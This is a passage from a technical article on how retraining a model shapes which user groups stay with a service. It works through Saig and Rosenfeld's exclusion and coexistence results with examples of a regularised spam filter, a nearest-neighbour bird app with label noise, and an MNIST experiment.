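Suppose A's accuracy fell, so that $a' < a$. Then $b' < b$ too, and the company could serve both groups better at $p'$ by using its model from $p$. That contradicts the assumption that it had the best model at $p'$. So $a' \ge a$, and the same reasoning gives $b' \le b$.

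The difference $F_A - F_B$ therefore never decreases as A's share rises. A stable equilibrium with both groups present requires it to fall from positive to negative, so no such equilibrium exists.

By the same argument, once B is losing share, exact retraining can only speed up its decline or leave it unchanged, compared with never retraining. The recogniser's accuracies at a 70/30 split are those of a linear classifier in an illustration by Saig and Rosenfeld. If that classifier is the exact minimiser, accuracy will be at least 97% on A and at most 78% on B whenever A's share is larger than 70%. The ratio of A to B then grows by a factor of at least 1.24 per round. If the company never retrained the model, the factor would stay at 1.24.

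With three groups, a group's accuracy can fall as its share grows. Take groups B, A and C, whose members need the values 0, 0.8 and 1, and a company that chooses one value to minimise average squared distance. At shares of 40% B, 20% A and 40% C, the best value is 0.56. If A then gains ten points of share from C, the best value drops to 0.54, which is further from A's 0.8, because there are fewer members of C to offset B's low value. C's loss rises by more than A's, so A still gains relative to C, as the convexity proof requires.

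### From 51% to 95% in four rounds

The squared-loss example from Hashimoto and colleagues, in which A needs $-1$, B needs $+1$ and retention is $e^{-R}$, shows the whole process in a closed population. If A has share $p$, the company sets $\theta = 1 - 2p$, and the two losses are

$$R_A = 4(1-p)^2, \qquad R_B = 4p^2.$$

The ratio of A users to B users changes each round by the ratio of their retention rates:

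$$\frac{e^{-R_A}}{e^{-R_B}} = e^{4p^2 - 4(1-p)^2} = e^{8p-4}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the factor is 1 and the split stays even. Above 0.5 the factor is greater than 1 and increases as A grows. The table follows 10,000 users who start with a 51/49 split.

| Round | A's share | A's loss | B's loss | A's users | B's users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0% | 0.96 | 1.04 | 5,100 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 53.0% | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1,952 | 1,731 |
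| 2 | 58.9% | 0.68 | 1.39 | 807 | 563 |
| 3 | 74.5% | 0.26 | 2.22 | 410 | 141 |
| 4 | 95.4% | 0.01 | 3.64 | 316 | 15 |

Both groups shrink, but A shrinks more slowly, so it comes to dominate the user base. By round 4 the model fits A almost perfectly, and A loses hardly anyone after that. Accuracy is excellent, but only about 3% of the company's original users remain.

The lowest average loss at share $p$ is $pR_A + (1-p)R_B = 4p(1-p)$. This curve is the valley turned upside down, peaking at an even split and falling to zero at either end. Its slope is $4 - 8p$, which equals $R_A - R_B$, as the proof requires.

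Near 50% the gap triples each round, so starting ten times closer to an even split, at 50.1%, delays the collapse by only about two rounds.

How long exclusion takes depends heavily on how users behave. If retention were $e^{-R/100}$, about 99% of users would stay each round at an even split, and A would need about 235 rounds to grow from 51% to 95%, which is four and a half years of weekly retraining. Saig and Rosenfeld point out that their theorems describe only the limit and give no rates. A company could replace its product or change its market long before a group disappears.

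### What the theorem assumes about users

The rule that shares move towards better-served groups has an exact form, called *positive correlation*. Whenever the shares are moving,

$$\sum_k F_k\,\frac{dp_k}{dt} > 0.$$

This condition is weaker than requiring every group with above-average accuracy to grow, because it restricts only the overall movement. The replicator equation satisfies it, as do some processes without invitations, such as content creators copying the strategies of more successful creators.

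Saig and Rosenfeld also assume that the shares respond continuously and come to rest only where all the groups present do equally well and no absent group would do better. The replicator equation doesn't quite satisfy the second assumption, because a group with no members can't grow, however well the model would serve it. But a state that leaves out a group the model would serve better is unstable, since a few new members would start that group growing. Their model also leaves out training data from past users.

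*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), by Dean, Curmei and colleagues, shows how much the assumption about users matters. In their model, groups have fixed total sizes and divide their time among several services. Group $i$ makes up a fraction $\beta_i$ of the population, and a fraction $\alpha_{ij}$ of it uses service $j$, which has model $\theta_j$. The total loss is

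$$\sum_i \sum_j \beta_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,R_i(\theta_j).$$

Users reduce this total when they move to a service with a lower loss, and services reduce it when they retrain. For convex losses, the lowest total the services can reach is a concave function of the allocations, for the same reason that $V$ is convex. Each group therefore normally uses only one service at a stable equilibrium. A group can remain split only if each of its services gives it the lowest loss any model could, and tiny changes in the losses can end such a split.

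Dean and colleagues simulated this with 2018 census data from California. Three services predicted commuting times for six racial groups, each making up between 1.2% and 61% of the population. Each group began almost evenly split among the services and ended up using only one. The data were real, but the users' choices followed the model's rules, so the result is evidence about the model's mathematics more than about how commuters behave.

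A service in this model can hold several different groups even under exact minimisation. Suppose there are two services, two equally large groups that need the values 0 and 1, and a third group that needs 10. One service can settle at 0.5 and keep the first two groups, while the other settles at 10 and serves the third. This is stable because 0.5 suits each of the first two groups far better than 10 does.

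This is consistent with Theorem 1. Dean and colleagues' groups compare services, and better service for one group doesn't make another shrink. In Theorem 1, a group that grows more slowly than the others loses share even if its members have nowhere better to go. Exclusion therefore depends on groups being able to keep outgrowing each other, and a limit on each group's size can prevent it.

### Groups that share a best model

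Theorem 1 does not cover groups that share a best model. Saig and Rosenfeld extend it to these groups and show that they can persist together if the shared model is equally accurate for each. With two such groups, $V$ is flat, so any split of users between them can last, but none is stable in the strict sense.

Two groups that share the same best model still can't coexist unless it is equally accurate for both. Suppose that two groups of callers speak in the same way, but one group usually calls from noisy streets. The same recogniser is best for both, with an accuracy of 95% on the quiet calls and 90% on the noisy ones. Neither group's data makes the model worse for the other, but the ratio of quiet callers to noisy callers still grows by a factor of 1.056 per round. The quiet callers go from half of the users to 95% in about 55 rounds.

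So groups can exclude each other even when they have no conflict over the model, simply because one is harder to serve. A model that removes the conflict between accents would not prevent this unless it were also large enough to learn every accent perfectly.

### Patient and impatient groups

Users may also differ in how they react to mistakes. One group might have good alternatives and leave quickly, while another has none. Saig and Rosenfeld show that, for two groups, these differences don't make coexistence possible as long as each group's retention is a continuous function that increases with its accuracy. By the swapping argument, accuracy on A can't fall and accuracy on B can't rise as A's share rises, so A's retention rate can't fall and B's can't rise. Here too, A's rate minus B's can't go from positive to negative.

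The tipping point moves if one group is more patient than the other. In the example with needs of $-1$ and $+1$, suppose B's users are less sensitive to loss and stay with probability $e^{-R/2}$, while A's still stay with probability $e^{-R}$. Retention is then equal when $2p^2 = 4(1-p)^2$, which happens when A has 58.6% of the users. At that point, B's loss is twice A's. If A starts with 55% of the users, it has the majority and the lower loss, but its share still falls to 49.9%, 37.5% and 14.3% over the next three rounds.

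With more than two groups, Saig and Rosenfeld's proof covers only retention functions that are straight lines with the same slope, $\nu_k(x) = ax - b_k$, where $x$ is accuracy. The potential is then $aV(p) - \sum_k b_k p_k$. Subtracting a linear function doesn't affect curvature, so the potential is still convex and the rest of the proof applies.

For smooth, strongly convex losses, Hashimoto and colleagues' matrix $S = GH^{-1}G^\top$ gives a local result that allows any number of groups and different slopes. At a coexistence equilibrium of a closed population, every group must keep the same fraction $\nu^*$ of its users. Let $N_k$ be the size of group $k$, $N$ the total, and $s_k$ how sharply the group's retention falls with its loss. If the group sizes change by small amounts $\delta_k$, then one round later the changes are approximately

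$$\delta_k^{\text{next}} = \nu^*\delta_k + \frac{N_k s_k}{N}\sum_j S_{kj}\,\delta_j.$$

The matrix in the second term has no negative eigenvalues, because it is a positive semidefinite matrix with its rows multiplied by positive numbers. So no small disturbance shrinks faster than the population, which changes by the factor $\nu^*$. To this approximation, the shares never return to the equilibrium, however patient each group is.

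### Which loss do users react to?

Nothing in the proof depends on accuracy in particular. Saig and Rosenfeld state the central lemma for a general loss, and the example with squared distance already used one. If $R_k(h)$ is the loss of group $k$ under model $h$, the lowest average loss is

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_k p_k R_k(h).$$

A minimum of linear functions is concave, so its negative is convex and takes the place of $V$. The proof then works as before if $R_k$ is also the loss that determines whether users stay. For example, the hinge loss would also lead to exclusion if users left in proportion to their hinge loss.

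This result depends on the company minimising the same loss that users react to. If the two losses differ, the swapping argument still applies to the one the company minimises, so that loss can't rise for A as A's share grows. But the loss that A's users react to may rise, because a model can improve by one measure and get worse by another. $F_A - F_B$ can then fall through zero, which stable coexistence requires.

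When users respond as Theorem 1 assumes, groups with different best models can therefore coexist stably only if what the company minimises differs from what its users react to. Distributionally robust training can create this difference by changing the groups' weights. Standard ERM weights users equally, so the difference has to come from another source, such as a surrogate loss or a finite, noisy training sample.

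Saig and Rosenfeld describe the ideal as unlimited data and computing power, but the proof holds for any model class $\mathcal{H}$, so a small model trained exactly still leads to exclusion. If all groups respond to loss in the same way, a penalty on complicated models doesn't prevent exclusion by itself either. It adds a number to each model's average loss that doesn't depend on the groups' shares, so every line stays straight and keeps its slope. In the swapping argument, the penalties cancel when the two inequalities are added, and $a' - a \ge b' - b$ still holds.

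The same argument limits how much a small gap can do. Suppose users react to accuracy, and the company's model always comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best overall accuracy in its class. Each of the two inequalities can then fail by at most $\varepsilon$. Writing $\Delta(p)$ for $F_A - F_B$ at share $p$, the result becomes

$$\Delta(p') - \Delta(p) \ge -\frac{2\varepsilon}{p'-p}.$$

Suppose a service has a stable even split, and its model is two percentage points more accurate on the smaller group when the split moves to 40/60 or 60/40. $\Delta$ then falls by four points while A's share rises by 20 points, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.4 points. If the model were always within 0.1 points of the best, the difference at those two splits could be at most half a point.

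## Coexistence through a surrogate loss

Most companies train on a surrogate loss instead of minimising the error rate directly. Stable coexistence needs a gap between what a company minimises and what its users react to, and a surrogate loss can create one. Saig and Rosenfeld prove in Theorem 2 that such a gap can be enough, by constructing two groups whose coexistence is stable and mutualistic when the company trains with a standard method called the soft-margin support vector machine (Soft-SVM).

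### Why companies don't minimise errors directly

A hypothetical spam filter measures how much each message looks like spam, on a scale $x$ from $-1$ to $1$. It gives the message a score $wx + b$ and marks it as spam if the score is positive, so the decision boundary is at $x = -b/w$. The true label $y$ is $+1$ for spam and $-1$ for legitimate mail.

Training this filter by minimising its error rate directly is difficult. A tiny change in $w$ or $b$ usually changes no decisions, so the error rate stays the same and doesn't show which way to adjust them. With many features, finding the model with the fewest errors is also computationally hard.

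The *hinge loss* avoids both problems:

$$\max\{0,\; 1 - y(wx+b)\}.$$

A spam message with a score of 2 has a hinge loss of 0. A score of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.7, although the filter classifies the message correctly, and a score of $-1$ gives a loss of 2. The loss is convex in $w$ and $b$, so a computer can find its minimum by repeatedly adjusting $w$ and $b$ to reduce the loss.

Soft-SVM adds a penalty on the slope, so it minimises

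$$(\text{average hinge loss}) + \lambda w^2.$$

The penalty is a form of *regularisation*, which discourages extreme models that fit the quirks of a small training set. A larger $\lambda$ gives a flatter slope.

### How regularisation works against a rare class

With slope $w$, a correctly classified message has zero hinge loss only if it is at least $1/w$ from the boundary. Strong regularisation makes $w$ small, so even messages far from the boundary contribute to the loss.

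Suppose 75 of the 100 messages that contribute to the loss are spam. Raising $b$ by 0.01 lowers the loss on each spam message by 0.01 and raises it on each legitimate message by the same amount, so the total loss falls by 0.5. The boundary therefore moves into the legitimate messages until equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages still contribute. By then the filter may be blocking a lot of legitimate mail.

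Other classifiers show the same bias as the invented filter. *On the Precise Error Analysis of Support Vector Machines* (2020) derives the error rates of Soft-SVM in a large-sample model and finds that the class with more training data has the lower error rate, with no bias when the classes are balanced. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) cites a similar finding by Balestriero and colleagues that stronger weight decay, a penalty on a neural network's weights, favoured common classes over rare ones in image classifiers.

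Regularisation can also disadvantage groups of people. *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (2020) varied regularisation strength and a group's under-representation in the desirable class on two datasets, Adult and Recidivism. These two factors interacted to make classifiers predict the desirable outcome too rarely. *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (2021) found that stronger regularisation increased this bias in decision trees, gradient boosting, neural networks and logistic regression.

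### Two groups with opposite biases

In Saig and Rosenfeld's construction, the true boundary is at $x = 0$ for both groups. In terms of the spam filter, 75% of group A's messages are legitimate and 75% of group B's are spam. In each group, most of the common class lies far from the boundary, while the rare class clusters close to it. A's few spam messages are well disguised, and B's few legitimate messages look a lot like spam.

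The densities are triangular. At a distance $u$ from the boundary, a group's common class has density $0.75 \times 2u$ and its rare class has density $0.25 \times 2(1-u)$. Group B is the mirror image of group A.

When the groups are the same size, half of all messages are spam and the two biases cancel. The filter puts its boundary at 0 and classifies every message correctly.

Now suppose that B grows. Spam becomes more common, so the boundary moves to some point $-t$ among the legitimate messages. The filter then blocks the legitimate messages between $-t$ and 0, which lowers the two groups' accuracies by

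$$\text{A: } 0.75\,t^2, \qquad \text{B: } 0.25\,(2t - t^2).$$

With the boundary at $-0.1$, A loses $0.75 \times 0.01$, or 0.75 percentage points. B loses $0.25 \times 0.19$, or 4.75 points. B has fewer legitimate messages than A, but far more of them are close to the boundary. B, the group that grew, now has the lower accuracy, so its share falls back. If A grows instead, the boundary moves into the spam and A loses more.

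Solving the minimisation for $\lambda = 0.05$ with unlimited data gives these results:

| B's share | Boundary | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | −0.012 | 99.99% | 99.4% |
| 80% | −0.039 | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| 100% | −0.089 | 99.4% | 95.8% |

B gets 95.8% as the only group and 100% when it shares the service equally with A. The same is true of A, so the coexistence is mutualistic. The even split is the only stable state. If everyone were in B, the filter would still serve a newcomer from A better, so a few newcomers would start A growing again.

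The pull towards the even split is weak, though. If users stay with a probability equal to their group's accuracy, a small gap takes about 50 rounds of retraining to halve.

### Errors and hinge loss move in opposite directions

This works only because users react to errors. When B grows from 50% to 60%, its error rate rises from zero to 0.6% while A's stays close to zero, but B's average hinge loss is about 0.002 lower than A's. Training favours the larger group on hinge loss, and that group gets more wrong decisions as a result.

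If users reacted to their hinge loss instead, B would keep growing, and the swapping argument would rule out stable coexistence. People notice a blocked message but don't normally see the score behind it, so for a spam filter it is more natural to assume that they react to errors. This assumption is less obvious for a product that shows its confidence or ranks results by score.

### A gap in the published proof

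Saig and Rosenfeld's proof assumes regularisation strong enough to keep $w$ below 1. Every message then contributes to the loss when $b$ is near zero, and the direction $b$ moves depends only on which class is more common. The proof also assumes that a small change in shares causes a small change in $b$.

That step fails under their definition of Soft-SVM, which penalises $w$ but not $b$. At an even split, a range of values of $b$ gives the same loss. As soon as B has a majority, the best $b$ jumps to the end of that range or beyond. If $w$ is about 0.5, the boundary jumps past $-1$ and the filter marks everything as spam. B's accuracy is then 75% and A's is 25%, so B takes over.

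The theorem is still true. The argument works if $w$ is between 1 and 2 at the even split, as in the table, where $w$ is about 1.65. It also works for smaller $w$ if the penalty covers $b$, as it does in some standard software.

### What happens when the regularisation changes

Saig and Rosenfeld also trained Soft-SVM classifiers on these two groups with three strengths of regularisation:

| $\lambda$ | Equilibria | Stable equilibria |
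|---|---|---|
| 10 | three | only A; only B |
| 100 | one | the even split |
| 1000 | five | only A; only B; the even split |

With weak regularisation, the slope is steep and only messages near the boundary contribute to the loss. B's rare legitimate messages cluster there and outnumber its spam within a distance of 0.5 from the boundary. So when B grows, the boundary moves the other way, into the spam. This hurts A, whose disguised spam lies just across the boundary, and A shrinks further.

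As regularisation gets stronger, messages further from the boundary start to contribute, until the contributing messages from B include more spam than legitimate mail. The boundary then moves to B's disadvantage when B grows, which makes the even split stable.

With very strong regularisation, the boundary moves so far that the advantage can reverse. At $-0.5$, both groups lose 18.75 points. Any further and the filter starts to block the bulk of A's legitimate mail, so A loses more than B. If the penalty covers $b$ and every message contributes to the loss, the boundary is at

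$$-\frac{b}{w} = -0.857\,(2q-1),$$

where $q$ is B's share. It reaches $-0.5$ when B has 79% of the users, which agrees with the unstable equilibria that Saig and Rosenfeld found at roughly 20/80 and 80/20. If B has 70%, it shrinks back to half. If it has 90%, the filter is 77.5% accurate on B and 64.7% on A, and A disappears.

The values of $\lambda$ in the experiment can't be on the same scale as in the formula above, where $\lambda = 10$ would already give a very flat slope of about 0.03. But the formula produces the same sequence as the experiment. The even split is unstable when $\lambda$ is below about 0.026. It is the only stable state between about 0.026 and 0.097, and one of three stable states from about 0.097 until the jump in $b$ begins at about 0.29.

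### A tuning choice made for other reasons

Companies normally choose $\lambda$ to get good accuracy on new data. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* cites a 2017 study that reported a typical gain of 1–2% from weight decay on ImageNet, a standard image dataset. A company choosing $\lambda$ for this reason would not be considering which user groups will survive, but in this construction its choice determines whether they can coexist.

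Careful tuning could even remove the stability. Suppose B has 60% of the users and the company tests several values of $\lambda$ on held-out messages. At $\lambda = 0.05$, overall accuracy is about 99.7%. At $\lambda$ of about 0.026, the boundary stays at 0 whatever the shares are, and accuracy is 100%. The company would prefer the second value, which leaves the 60/40 split unchanged but allows further disturbances to move it anywhere.

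Correcting the bias directly could do the same. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) analyses a common remedy that requires a different margin for the rare class, which moves the boundary away from that class and towards the common one. If the correction put the boundary at 0 for every split, both groups would always get perfect accuracy, and nothing would restore a disturbed split. Users would be better served at every split except 50/50, where accuracy was already perfect.

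Stability here depends on the company tolerating a bias. With one feature and unlimited data, the company could easily remove that bias by weakening the regularisation. In a real system with many features and limited data, doing so may cause overfitting, so the company may have to accept some bias.

### Is the example built to order?

Saig and Rosenfeld describe the construction as carefully crafted. It is enough to prove Theorem 2, which claims only that suitable data distributions exist, but a sceptic can accept the theorem and still expect groups to be excluded in almost all cases.

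A more specific objection is that these groups could coexist without the surrogate loss. The same model, with its boundary at 0, is perfect for both, so Theorem 1 doesn't predict exclusion. Under exact minimisation, both groups would have 100% accuracy at every split, and any split could last. The surrogate loss causes the errors that each group has when alone, and the other group's presence cancels them. "Mutualistic" therefore means only that each group does better sharing the service than it would alone under the same flawed training method.

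A small change to the example answers this objection. If A's true boundary is at $0.01$ and B's is at $-0.01$, the groups label the messages in between differently. Exact minimisation then fits the larger group perfectly, with 100% accuracy on that group and 99.5% on the smaller one, so the smaller group eventually disappears. With Soft-SVM at $\lambda = 0.05$ and 80% of users in B, the boundary is at about $-0.044$. Accuracy is about 99.4% on A and 98.3% on B, so B shrinks. By symmetry, A shrinks when it has 80% of users. A stable mixture must therefore exist between those two splits, so here the surrogate loss prevents an exclusion that exact minimisation would cause.

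The same reasoning shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact shapes or the perfect symmetry. As long as each group is clearly worse served when it has a large majority, small changes to the data may move the stable mixture but can't remove it. The groups don't have to be perfectly separable either, and the 75% figure can change. With a 60/40 imbalance, for example, messages up to 0.8 from the boundary, rather than 0.5, have to contribute to the loss, so the regularisation must be stronger.

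The mechanism requires the groups to have opposite class imbalances, because otherwise their biases would add up instead of cancelling. It also requires each group's rare class to lie close to the boundary. If both classes were spread evenly, then with a boundary at $-0.1$, A would lose 7.5 points and B 2.5, and the group that grew would gain an advantage.

Both conditions are plausible for some services. People with private email addresses may receive little spam apart from the well-disguised kind, and a company's public enquiries address may receive mostly spam, along with a few legitimate messages from strangers. The studies of regularisation and bias support the first step of the mechanism, in which regularisation favours the common class, but they don't test the rest of it, including whether real user groups complement each other in this way.

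Even that first step may be small in practice. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that using tuned weight decay instead of none changed fairness metrics by less than 0.5% in most cases. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that average accuracy was highest with almost no regularisation. Strong regularisation left the worst-group error of ordinary ERM about the same or made it worse.

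A small bias can still determine the direction in which shares move, but it has to outweigh any real conflict between the groups. In the modified spam filter, the groups disagree on only about half a percent of each group's messages. If they disagreed on many more, the same regularisation might not keep both groups.

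## Coexistence through memorised label noise

Training labels are often wrong, and a model that fits its training data closely enough reproduces the mistakes. A linear classifier like the Soft-SVM is usually too simple to match every label, but a large neural network can match nearly all of them, including the wrong ones. An *interpolating* model matches every training label. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that interpolation can also make coexistence stable, using a classifier simple enough to work through by hand.

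This classifier, *1-nearest-neighbour* (1-NN), stores the training set and gives each new example the label of the most similar stored one. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero unless two identical examples have different labels. No model can have a lower average loss on the same data, so 1-NN is literally ERM.

Copying labels makes 1-NN sensitive to noise. Suppose there are two possible labels, and 20% of both old and new examples have the wrong one, at random. A model that always predicts the true class disagrees with 20% of the new labels. 1-NN disagrees when exactly one of the copied label and the new label is wrong, which happens $2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$ of the time. More data doesn't help, because even a very close neighbour is mislabelled 20% of the time. *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (2016) proves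 that the error of 1-NN doesn't approach the best possible error as the data grow, even when both classes are equally noisy. With this kind of noise, a majority vote among more neighbours does approach it.

### How one group cleans the other's labels

An invented example of Saig and Rosenfeld's construction is an app that learns to identify birds from the labels its users give their photos. Group A lives on the coast, and 80% of its photos show gulls and 20% show hawks. Group B lives inland, and the proportions are reversed. Users hurry through photos of their group's more common bird and label 20% of them as the other bird, but they check photos of the rarer one carefully and always label them correctly.

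If the app has 1,000 photos from A and none from B, 160 of the 800 gulls (20%) are mislabelled and all 200 hawks are labelled correctly. Adding 1,000 photos from B brings in 200 correctly labelled gulls, which lowers the label error rate for gulls to 160 in 1,000, or 16%. But B also adds 800 hawks, 160 of them mislabelled, which raises the rate for hawks from zero to 16%. Each group's data therefore lowers the label error rate in the other group's common class and raises it in that group's rare class.

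In general, let $\beta$ be the fraction of a group's photos that show its common bird, $\alpha$ the fraction of those that have the wrong label, and $p$ A's share of the users. The error rates among the app's gull and hawk photos are then

$$a_G = \frac{\alpha\beta p}{\beta p + (1-\beta)(1-p)}, \qquad a_H = \frac{\alpha\beta(1-p)}{\beta(1-p) + (1-\beta)p}.$$

The construction assumes that gulls and hawks look so different that a gull's nearest neighbours are always other gulls. The labelling mistakes are also random, so a mislabelled gull looks no more like a hawk than any other gull does.

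Saig and Rosenfeld measure accuracy on new examples whose labels are noisy in the same way. A user who mistakes a gull for a hawk thinks the app is wrong when it correctly identifies the gull. An app that always named the right bird would therefore agree with each group only $1 - \alpha\beta = 84\%$ of the time, which is the highest accuracy any model can reach.

### When is the even split stable?

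When a user from A submits a gull, 1-NN identifies it correctly with probability $1-a_G$. The app and the user agree if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$(1-\alpha)(1-a_G) + \alpha a_G = \alpha + (1-2\alpha)(1-a_G).$$

A's users always label hawks correctly, so there the probability of agreement is $1-a_H$. A's fitness is therefore

$$F_A = \beta\big[\alpha + (1-2\alpha)(1-a_G)\big] + (1-\beta)(1-a_H).$$

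B's fitness is the same with $a_G$ and $a_H$ swapped. Subtracting gives

$$F_A - F_B = -(a_G - a_H)\,\big[2\beta(1-\alpha) - 1\big].$$

At an even split $a_G = a_H$, so the groups do equally well. As A's share rises, $a_G$ rises and $a_H$ falls. The difference in fitness therefore falls through zero, as stability requires, exactly when there is some noise and the bracket is positive:

$$0 < \alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2\beta}.$$

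The bracket is positive when more than half of A's photos have the label "gull". This fraction is $\beta(1-\alpha)$, which is 64% in the example. The error rate $\alpha$ must therefore be below 37.5% when $\beta = 0.8$ and below 16.7% when $\beta = 0.6$.

The upper limit exists because noise makes correct answers less useful to the group that produces the noise. In the example, raising the app's accuracy on gulls by one point raises A's fitness by $0.8 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.48$ points and B's by 0.2. If 40% of A's gulls had wrong labels, A would gain only 0.16 points, less than B's 0.2. Mislabelled gulls would then hurt B more than A, and the even split would be unstable.

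Saig and Rosenfeld reach the same condition by comparing accuracy on the two groups when only one of them uses the app. If the app trains on A alone, its accuracy is 74.4% on A and would be 80.0% on B. A few newcomers from B would therefore grow as a share of users, as would a few newcomers from A if all users were from B.

### Stable, but worse for both

At an even split, both groups have an accuracy of 73.1%, which is 1.3 points lower than either would have as the only group. For A, cleaner gull labels add 1.9 points, but mistakes on hawks cost 3.2. In general, sharing a 1-NN classifier costs each group

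$$2\alpha^2\beta(1-\beta)$$

in accuracy. (Saig and Rosenfeld print half this amount, which doesn't match the accuracies in the same proof.) This cost is positive whenever each group has both birds and some labels are wrong, so coexistence under 1-NN is never mutualistic in this construction.

A stable equilibrium can be worse for everyone because the shares respond only to the difference between the groups. When everyone is in A, an inland user would be better off than a coastal user, so B grows. B's growth makes the app worse for A, and by the time the groups are equally well off, B has lost its own advantage.

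### Asking more neighbours

A *k-nearest-neighbour* classifier (k-NN) takes a majority vote among the $k$ most similar training examples. Let $\phi_k(a)$ be the probability that the vote is right when each label is wrong with probability $a$. For three neighbours,

$$\phi_3(a) = (1-a)^3 + 3a(1-a)^2.$$

Replacing $1-a_G$ and $1-a_H$ with $\phi_k(a_G)$ and $\phi_k(a_H)$ in the formulas above gives the accuracies for any odd $k$. The vote is less reliable when the labels are noisier, so the stability condition stays the same. For the last column of the table, we assume that users stay with probability equal to their group's accuracy.

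| Neighbours | A's accuracy as the only group | B's accuracy when training uses only A | Both groups at 50/50 | Rounds for a small gap to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4% | 80.0% | 73.1% | 28 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 81.9% | 79.3% | 38 |
| 5 | 81.2% | 82.8% | 81.8% | 58 |

With three or five neighbours, coexistence is stable and mutualistic because the vote corrects most errors when they are rare but a smaller fraction as they become common. With three neighbours, 20% label noise produces 10.4% errors, while 16% noise produces 6.9%. A therefore does better with 16% noise in both classes than with 20% in its common class and none in its rare one. Simulations by Saig and Rosenfeld match the formula.

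But a classifier that takes a vote doesn't memorise every label. When trained on A alone, 3-NN reproduces a mislabelled gull's label only if at least one of the other two neighbours is also mislabelled, which happens 36% of the time. 5-NN reproduces the wrong label 18% of the time. The mutualistic cases therefore come from classifiers that partly average out the noise and, unlike 1-NN, don't exactly minimise training error.

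Larger votes also weaken the tendency to return to the even split. At seven neighbours each group gains 0.56 points from sharing, down from 0.62 at five. With a very large vote and enough data, both groups would get 84% at every split, and no split would be stable. As with the regularisation of the spam filter, a company that tuned $k$ for accuracy could remove the effect that lets its user groups coexist.

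### Adding a real disagreement

A model that always names the right bird is best for both groups and equally accurate for each. Exact minimisation therefore wouldn't drive either group out of this service, but it also wouldn't restore the split between them if it were disturbed. The example can show whether memorisation prevents exclusion only if it is changed so that no single model is best for both groups.

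Suppose a small fraction $c$ of each group's photos show a third bird, the skua, which coastal users always label as a gull and inland users always label as a hawk. Under exact minimisation, the app labels skuas the way the larger group does. The app is then more accurate for the larger group by $c$, and the smaller group eventually disappears, however small $c$ is.

1-NN instead copies the label of one skua at random, so its probability of agreeing with A equals A's share of the photos. If A has 60% of the users, its advantage on skuas is 20 points, compared with 100 under exact minimisation. The noise in the gull and hawk labels can outweigh this small advantage. The even split is stable if skuas make up less than about 3.5% of the photos. This limit falls to 1.9% with three neighbours and 1.0% with five, because a larger vote follows the majority more closely and suppresses the noise.

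Memorised noise can therefore prevent exclusion, but only when the groups agree about nearly everything. The classifier that prevents exclusion at the highest level of disagreement is also the least accurate of the three.

### Which labels does each group get wrong?

The result depends on people mislabelling what they see most often. This is plausible if they get careless with routine cases, but people also make mistakes with things they don't know well. Suppose coastal users label all their gulls correctly and get 20% of their hawks wrong, and inland users do the reverse. With 1-NN trained on A alone, accuracy is then 93.6% on A and 80.0% on B. A group's growth now reduces the noise in its own common class, so the model becomes more accurate for the larger group and the smaller one disappears. If both groups mislabelled both birds equally often, the error rates wouldn't depend on the split,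 and any split could last.

The mistakes also have to be scattered. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN* (Drory, Avidan and colleagues, 2018) contrasts random errors with those of an annotator who consistently labels poodles as cats. Consulting more neighbours can't correct the annotator's errors, because all the neighbours of a poodle have the same wrong label.

A similar pattern would undo coexistence in the bird app. Suppose the 20% of gulls that A mislabels are all young, B labels those gulls correctly, and B likewise mislabels all young hawks. The groups would then disagree about young birds. An app trained only on A's photos would agree with A's labels every time and with B's 80% of the time, so B could not return.

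Stability and accuracy also depend on whether users judge the app by the labels they gave. A user who recognises a gull might tap the wrong button when uploading its photo, but would still count "gull" as the correct answer. If everyone judged by the true species, scattered errors in the common class would make the even split stable at any noise level. 1-NN would be 84% accurate for a group whether it was alone or sharing equally. With three neighbours, accuracy would rise from 91.7% alone to 93.1% together. The 1.3-point drop in accuracy from sharing a 1-NN classifier therefore comes from judging predictions against wrong labels.

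### A neural network on handwritten digits

Saig and Rosenfeld tested the mechanism on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They gave group A four even digits for every odd one, and group B four odd digits for every even one. Among each group's common digits, they changed 20% of the labels to the next digit of the same parity, so some of A's 0s were labelled 2. The test labels had the same noise. These settings correspond to $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$, and the highest possible accuracy is again 84%.

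They trained a small convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images, on different mixtures of the two groups. The network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and training lasted 200 epochs, or passes through the data. They measured accuracy on test digits from each group for every mixture, then looked for the mixture at which the two accuracies were equal.

The only equilibrium was a stable mixture with a test accuracy of 80.4%. Both groups did better there than either did alone, so coexistence was mutualistic. The accuracies come from trained networks, but no real users decided whether to stay. Saig and Rosenfeld assumed that better-served groups grow, and the groups are an artificial division of one dataset of digits.

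Training accuracy averaged 98.7%, which is good evidence of memorisation. About 16% of the training labels were wrong, so a network that classified every digit correctly would have matched only 84% of the labels. Even if the 1.3% of labels that the trained networks failed to match were all wrong, the networks reproduced about 92% of the wrong labels.

The network's test accuracy of 80.4% lies between the even-split results for the three- and five-neighbour classifiers, although it memorised far more wrong labels than either of them would. Memorising a wrong label seems to have had little effect on how the network read similar new digits. If all its test errors came from memorised labels, the formula implies that it misread about 5% of new digits, compared with 16% for 1-NN.

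*Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) gives some theoretical support for this pattern. It proves that test error is not much worse than the best possible for the smallest networks that fit all the training data, including the noisy labels, and for networks drawn at random from those that do. The proof doesn't directly cover networks trained by gradient descent, like the one in the MNIST experiment.

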